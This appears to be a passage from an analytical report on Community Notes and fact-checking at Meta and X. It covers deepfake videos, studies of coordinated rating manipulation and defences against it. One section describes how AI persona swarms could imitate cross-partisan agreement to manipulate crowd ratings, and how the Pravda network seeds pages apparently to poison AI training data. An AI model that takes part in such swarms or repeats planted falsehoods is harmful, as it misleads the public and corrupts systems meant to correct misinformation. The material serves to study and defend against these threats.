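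Fact-checkers also may not rate a picture or video merely for being synthetic if it carries one of Meta's AI labels. That is sensible for an openly artificial picture, but many people won't notice the label. Community Notes contributors have no such restriction, but they cannot write notes on advertisements, so people who see ads depend on Meta's own labels. Meta said in a report to the European Union on the second half of 2025 that it had begun labelling advertising videos made or heavily edited with its own AI tools, which would leave out videos made with other companies' generators.

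Čejková describes a case from Czechia, where professional fact-checkers still work with Meta. Early in 2026, a fake news report spread on Facebook in which an AI version of a real newsreader announced that a prominent cardiologist had died after somebody pushed him under a metro train. The footage of the attack was real but came from an unrelated incident in New York. At the end, an AI version of the doctor accused his profession of hiding a miracle cure that cleans blood vessels. The fact-checking project Demagog investigated and reported the video, and Meta took it down, probably because its rules forbid promoting miracle cures. The account that posted the video was later active again.

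Notes alone would probably have worked less well against this video. Meta's system didn't operate in Czech, and enough Czech raters would have had to agree on a note for it to appear while the video was spreading. They would also have had to do more than spot signs of AI, because the clip mixed fabricated and authentic footage. But the case doesn't show that fact-checkers can keep up with such videos, since somebody has to catch each new version. Meta's published figures for notes also don't separate AI-generated media from other posts.

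### The argument over replacement

Supporters' first argument for notes is that they can cover more content than fact-checkers can. The Oversight Board had found in an earlier case that fact-checkers never reach most of the items in their queues. Notes can also cover opinions, politicians and local rumours. In places with few or no fact-checkers, they may be the only correction available, and anonymity may protect contributors who would be in danger if they published under their own names.

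In the most detailed reply, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) accept that crowds could cover more, but argue that a large pool of volunteers doesn't help much when most of their notes never appear. Three of the 16 authors worked for fact-checking organisations. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false claims published 1,060 posts on X, only one of which received a note, according to research cited by the Oversight Board.

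Some of the evidence against notes is weaker than it looks. Augenstein and colleagues cite a finding that the crowd was faster than experts in less than 6% of cases. This matches Saeed and colleagues' study of the Twitter pilot, in which nearly all the fact-checks were older than the tweets, so the crowd seldom had a chance to be faster. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, told the Board that a note on X takes 14 days to appear on average, but Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average of under three days.

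Meta's main complaint about fact-checkers was political bias, but Community Notes may not make corrections more even between the parties. Augenstein and colleagues report that notes on X mostly cite left-leaning news outlets with good records for accuracy, and that contributors propose notes on Republicans' posts more often than on Democrats' and rate those notes as more helpful. This may mean that fact-checkers were not especially biased, since a rule requiring agreement across the political divide led to a similar result, or that contributors pick up bias from the sources they cite. Neither explanation suggests that replacing fact-checkers with contributors would even out the corrections. People might still trust notes more, though the studies of X suggest that this is mostly because notes include explanations.

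The strongest argument for keeping professional fact-checkers is their expertise. Checking a new claim can mean calling a witness or finding an unpublished record, and volunteers seldom do this. Cutting fact-checkers' funding would also weaken the notes that rely on their work. The Board reports that Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026, but with less funding.

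Most critics want both professional fact-checking and Community Notes. The fact-checkers Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed thought notes suited simple, low-stakes claims, and some already watched them to see which rumours were spreading. Augenstein and colleagues suggest that volunteers handle claims somebody has already debunked while professionals investigate new and dangerous ones. They also propose letting fact-checkers approve good notes that partisan raters have blocked. That would get more of the accurate notes on divisive subjects published, but it would return the final decision to the people Meta accused of bias. A less contentious option is for fact-checkers to submit their own notes to the same raters as everyone else, though their corrections on the most divisive subjects would then often stay hidden.

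## Coordinated manipulation of crowd ratings

Contributors to Community Notes choose which notes to rate, so an organised group can have all its members rate the same note, whereas the paid raters in the news experiments judged articles the researchers assigned.

If raters choose which notes to rate, a group that makes up 1% of a pool of 100,000 raters can have all 1,000 of its members mark down a note it wants to keep hidden. If the platform instead invites 50 raters at random for each note, it will invite one member of the group for every two notes on average, and the chance of inviting five or more for any one note is about 1 in 7,000. To control a note, the group would need to become a large part of the pool.

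Meta seems to share this worry. According to Laprevotte, it concluded that its system was too slow and too open to manipulation to expand to more countries, though it began its Latin American test in September 2026.

### The busiest raters

Letting people choose which notes they rate gives some far more influence than others, even without coordination. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied 184 million ratings made by about 1.3 million people through December 2025. Around 20% of the raters made 80% of the ratings. People also returned to notes on the same accounts' posts more often than chance would predict. The most active 10% of raters were more one-sided than the rest, measured by whether they backed notes on Republicans' or Democrats' posts.

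The team then reran X's ranking without the ten busiest raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) disappeared. Some of these notes were probably close to the threshold and vulnerable to losing any ratings, and the test can't show whether they deserved to appear. Even so, that is a large effect for ten people out of 1.3 million.

### A simulated attack

Nobody knows which Community Notes on X are truly helpful or which raters are honest, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated both in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They created 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, each with a true helpfulness score, then generated about 1.8 million ratings and ran X's published code on them.

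Even with honest raters and the most favourable settings, the ranking hid 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. The figure rose above 80% when raters varied widely in how generous they were. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, the ranking hid only 1.3%, which suggests that a shortage of ratings causes much of the loss.

The ranking also displayed notes that did not meet the standard. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those displayed were not truly helpful. But many errors were small. In a population without polarisation or dishonest raters, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

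Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the ranking displayed no helpful notes. A coordinated group that marked down only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to hide all the helpful notes on that side, while the other side's notes appeared as usual. This imbalance would make the group easier to detect than raters who mark down helpful notes on both sides. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a group as small as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the notes it targeted.

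X filters out raters whose ratings rarely match the final outcome. This worked well while few raters were dishonest, but once about 12% were, they began to change the outcomes. Their ratings then matched the outcomes, so the filter no longer removed them.

These percentages are less alarming if they refer to all of X's raters, since 5% of a million is 50,000 people. But the simulation spread its dishonest raters' judgements randomly across the notes, whereas a real group could concentrate on a few. The simulated raters also behaved exactly as X's formula assumes people do, so real crowds may be harder to rank correctly.

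Attackers might also want to get a bad note displayed. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that a small coordinated group could exploit the core formula to do this for up to about a tenth of the weaker notes in X's historical data. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and X added a defence before the paper came out. The calculation leaves out X's other safeguards and the extra ratings that a note attracts once the public can see it.

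### Five accounts in a British election

The clearest documented case comes from the 2024 UK general election. According to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, five accounts worked together to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

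The group voted against 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. It also wrote its own notes saying that no correction was necessary, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high proportion of the corrective notes lost their helpful status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and neither X nor the Conservative and Labour press offices replied before publication. Indicator (2025) also reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, had complained in February 2025 that Community Notes were "being gamed".

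Five accounts are a tiny part of X's rater pool but can be a noticeable share of the raters on a single note. The median note in *Two Fault Lines* had 37 ratings, so five raters would supply about 14% of them. Notes on a prime minister's posts probably attract more ratings.

It is harder to tell how many notes disappeared because of the group. About 30% of displayed notes lose their status anyway, and the share is higher for notes on political posts and on posts from large accounts. Indicator also found that the group's arguments were sometimes right and that some of its attempts to remove notes failed. The case is good evidence that people have tried to manipulate Community Notes, but weaker evidence of how much effect they had.

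Notes can also stay hidden without any organised effort, as happened with a rumour about a rigged ballot count in Los Angeles. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), one post spreading it had 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote corrections, but raters could not agree on any of them. From the outside, ordinary partisan disagreement looks much like an organised campaign, and readers see no note in either case.

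### What AI changes

A human group has to recruit its members and keep them working. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas instead. Each would have a lasting identity and memory, and could vary its tone and timing while pursuing the same goal. This would weaken the common method of catching coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence.

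Such personas would be especially harmful to a crowd because a thousand accounts run by one operator all express that operator's opinion, however different they appear. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to imitate agreement across political divides, which is the signal a bridging system is designed to detect. Two of those colleagues, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, also worked on the 2021 experiment whose results favoured crowds.

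The use of AI personas to manipulate crowd ratings is still mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues point to fabricated news outlets and to deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but they describe no case of AI personas rating notes. Older influence campaigns often reached few people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such a campaign cheaper to run and easier to adapt, but it might still not persuade anyone.

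Outsiders would struggle to notice AI personas among the raters because contributors use pseudonyms. The public did not know who ran the most active account on Community Notes until Indicator's investigation, *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup*, traced it to Web3 Antivirus, a company that uses an automated process to publish notes on cryptocurrency scams. The account wrote useful warnings, but its data would have been just as anonymous if its notes had not been useful.

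### Planted evidence

Manipulators can also target the evidence that raters use. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda websites, publishes the same articles across hundreds of web addresses. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so Schroeder and colleagues conclude that they are mainly meant for the software that collects text for training AI models. That inference is reasonable, but how far the network has changed what AI models say is less certain.

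Planted pages could also mislead people who check claims. If hundreds of sites carry the same falsehood, raters who search separately may find different copies and mistake them for independent confirmation. An AI assistant that relies on one of these pages could repeat the falsehood to everyone who consults it.

There are early signs that this material reaches Community Notes. Alice, a company that sells tools for detecting online manipulation, examined 2,018 posts promoting Pravda content. Only 156 had notes, and 12% of those notes, or about 19, supported the content. Some of these may have come from people who believed the articles.

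AI note writers face a similar risk. X's own program checks that the page a note cites matches the post, but a planted page could pass that check. Li and Bakker found that their program preferred outlets with good records, a preference that offers more protection.

### Defences and their costs

X requires contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, which stops careless mass registration but costs a determined operator fairly little. Selvam and colleagues note that stricter checks would make attacks more expensive but also shut out honest contributors. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no formal identification, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents may need to stay anonymous. They suggest systems that periodically confirm a person is real without revealing who they are.

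Besides reaching the threshold, a note on X needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the political line. Any such rule delays accurate notes along with bad ones. Laprevotte's alternative rule displays a note only if it would still qualify after one more rating of the most hostile kind. Requiring notes to withstand more hostile ratings would protect against larger coordinated groups but delay more notes.

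Because X's filter relies on raters' past ratings, newcomers need time before their judgement fully counts, which leaves fewer usable ratings on new notes. The simulation showed that the filter also stops working when a hostile group is large enough to decide outcomes. *Two Fault Lines* cites a proposal to judge raters by their reliability instead of their agreement with others, but that requires an independent way to know who was right.

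X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. This works better against long campaigns than single attacks, because groups that attack many notes leave a clearer pattern. However, it may mistake real volunteers who care about the same subject for a coordinated group. X also recalculates scores without the busiest 0.1% of raters, and notes that do badly in this test must wait for more ratings.

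Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes displayed on one side, but in their own simulation the ranking often assigned notes to the wrong side.

Because X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, attackers can study the system's weaknesses and defenders can find suspicious accounts. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's builders said the team had to consider resistance to manipulation when designing a system with open code and data. Meta publishes much less, so journalists would have a harder time uncovering an operation like the British one there.

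**Random invitation.** X recently added a check that is closer to the method of the paid experiments. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also calculates a separate score from the ratings of contributors it has asked to rate, and it doesn't display the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if only a random 1% of raters could judge a given note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to control it.

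This defence keeps the system more open than stricter identity checks would, and it needn't delay notes if enough invited people respond. That may be difficult in small languages, where raters are already scarce. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can keep a bad note from appearing, but it doesn't restore a good note that a group has voted down. The British accounts were trying to vote down good notes.

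### Giving careful raters more weight

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing the ranking formula itself. X's model treats all the raters it accepts as equally good judges of quality once it has allowed for their politics and generosity. The new model predicts a rating as

μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n.

The only addition is ρ_u, which measures how closely a person's ratings follow note quality after the model has removed the effect of politics. It starts at 1 for everyone and ends up lower for people who vote purely by party, at random, or always the same way.

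For example, suppose that eight careful raters, each with a ρ of 1, rate a note 0.5 higher than their politics and habits predict. Four less reliable raters, each with a ρ of 0.5, rate it 0.5 lower. Ignoring the penalties, X's model gives the note the plain average, which is 0.17. The new model gives it

(8 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (8 × 1² + 4 × 0.5²) = 0.33.

The team tested the model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than X's model to reach the same accuracy, so it could speed up notes as well as protect them. Accuracy here means agreement with the same model's later estimate, made with more ratings, so a model that settled quickly on the wrong answer would also score well. In a separate test on invented data with known answers, the new model made smaller errors than X's, especially when many raters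 were unreliable.

Goyal and colleagues also simulated 100 groups of politically like-minded raters, each marking down good notes from the other side. The table shows the average squared change in the attacked notes' scores on a standardised scale.

| Raters in each group | X's model | Quality-sensitive model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
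| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

The new model reduced the damage, but most of it remained. These attackers were real contributors with established records, and the model evaluates contributors mainly on their records. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could earn influence by rating honestly and then misuse it, and that a large group could shift the quality scores the model uses to evaluate everyone.

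The model also gives some people more weight than others. The team argues that this is normal when combining information rather than counting votes, and found only a weak link between a person's weight and how partisan they were. The team could make the system harder to take over by starting newcomers at a weight of 0 instead of 1, so that they had to earn any influence. Notes would then take longer to gather enough support, particularly in their first hours.
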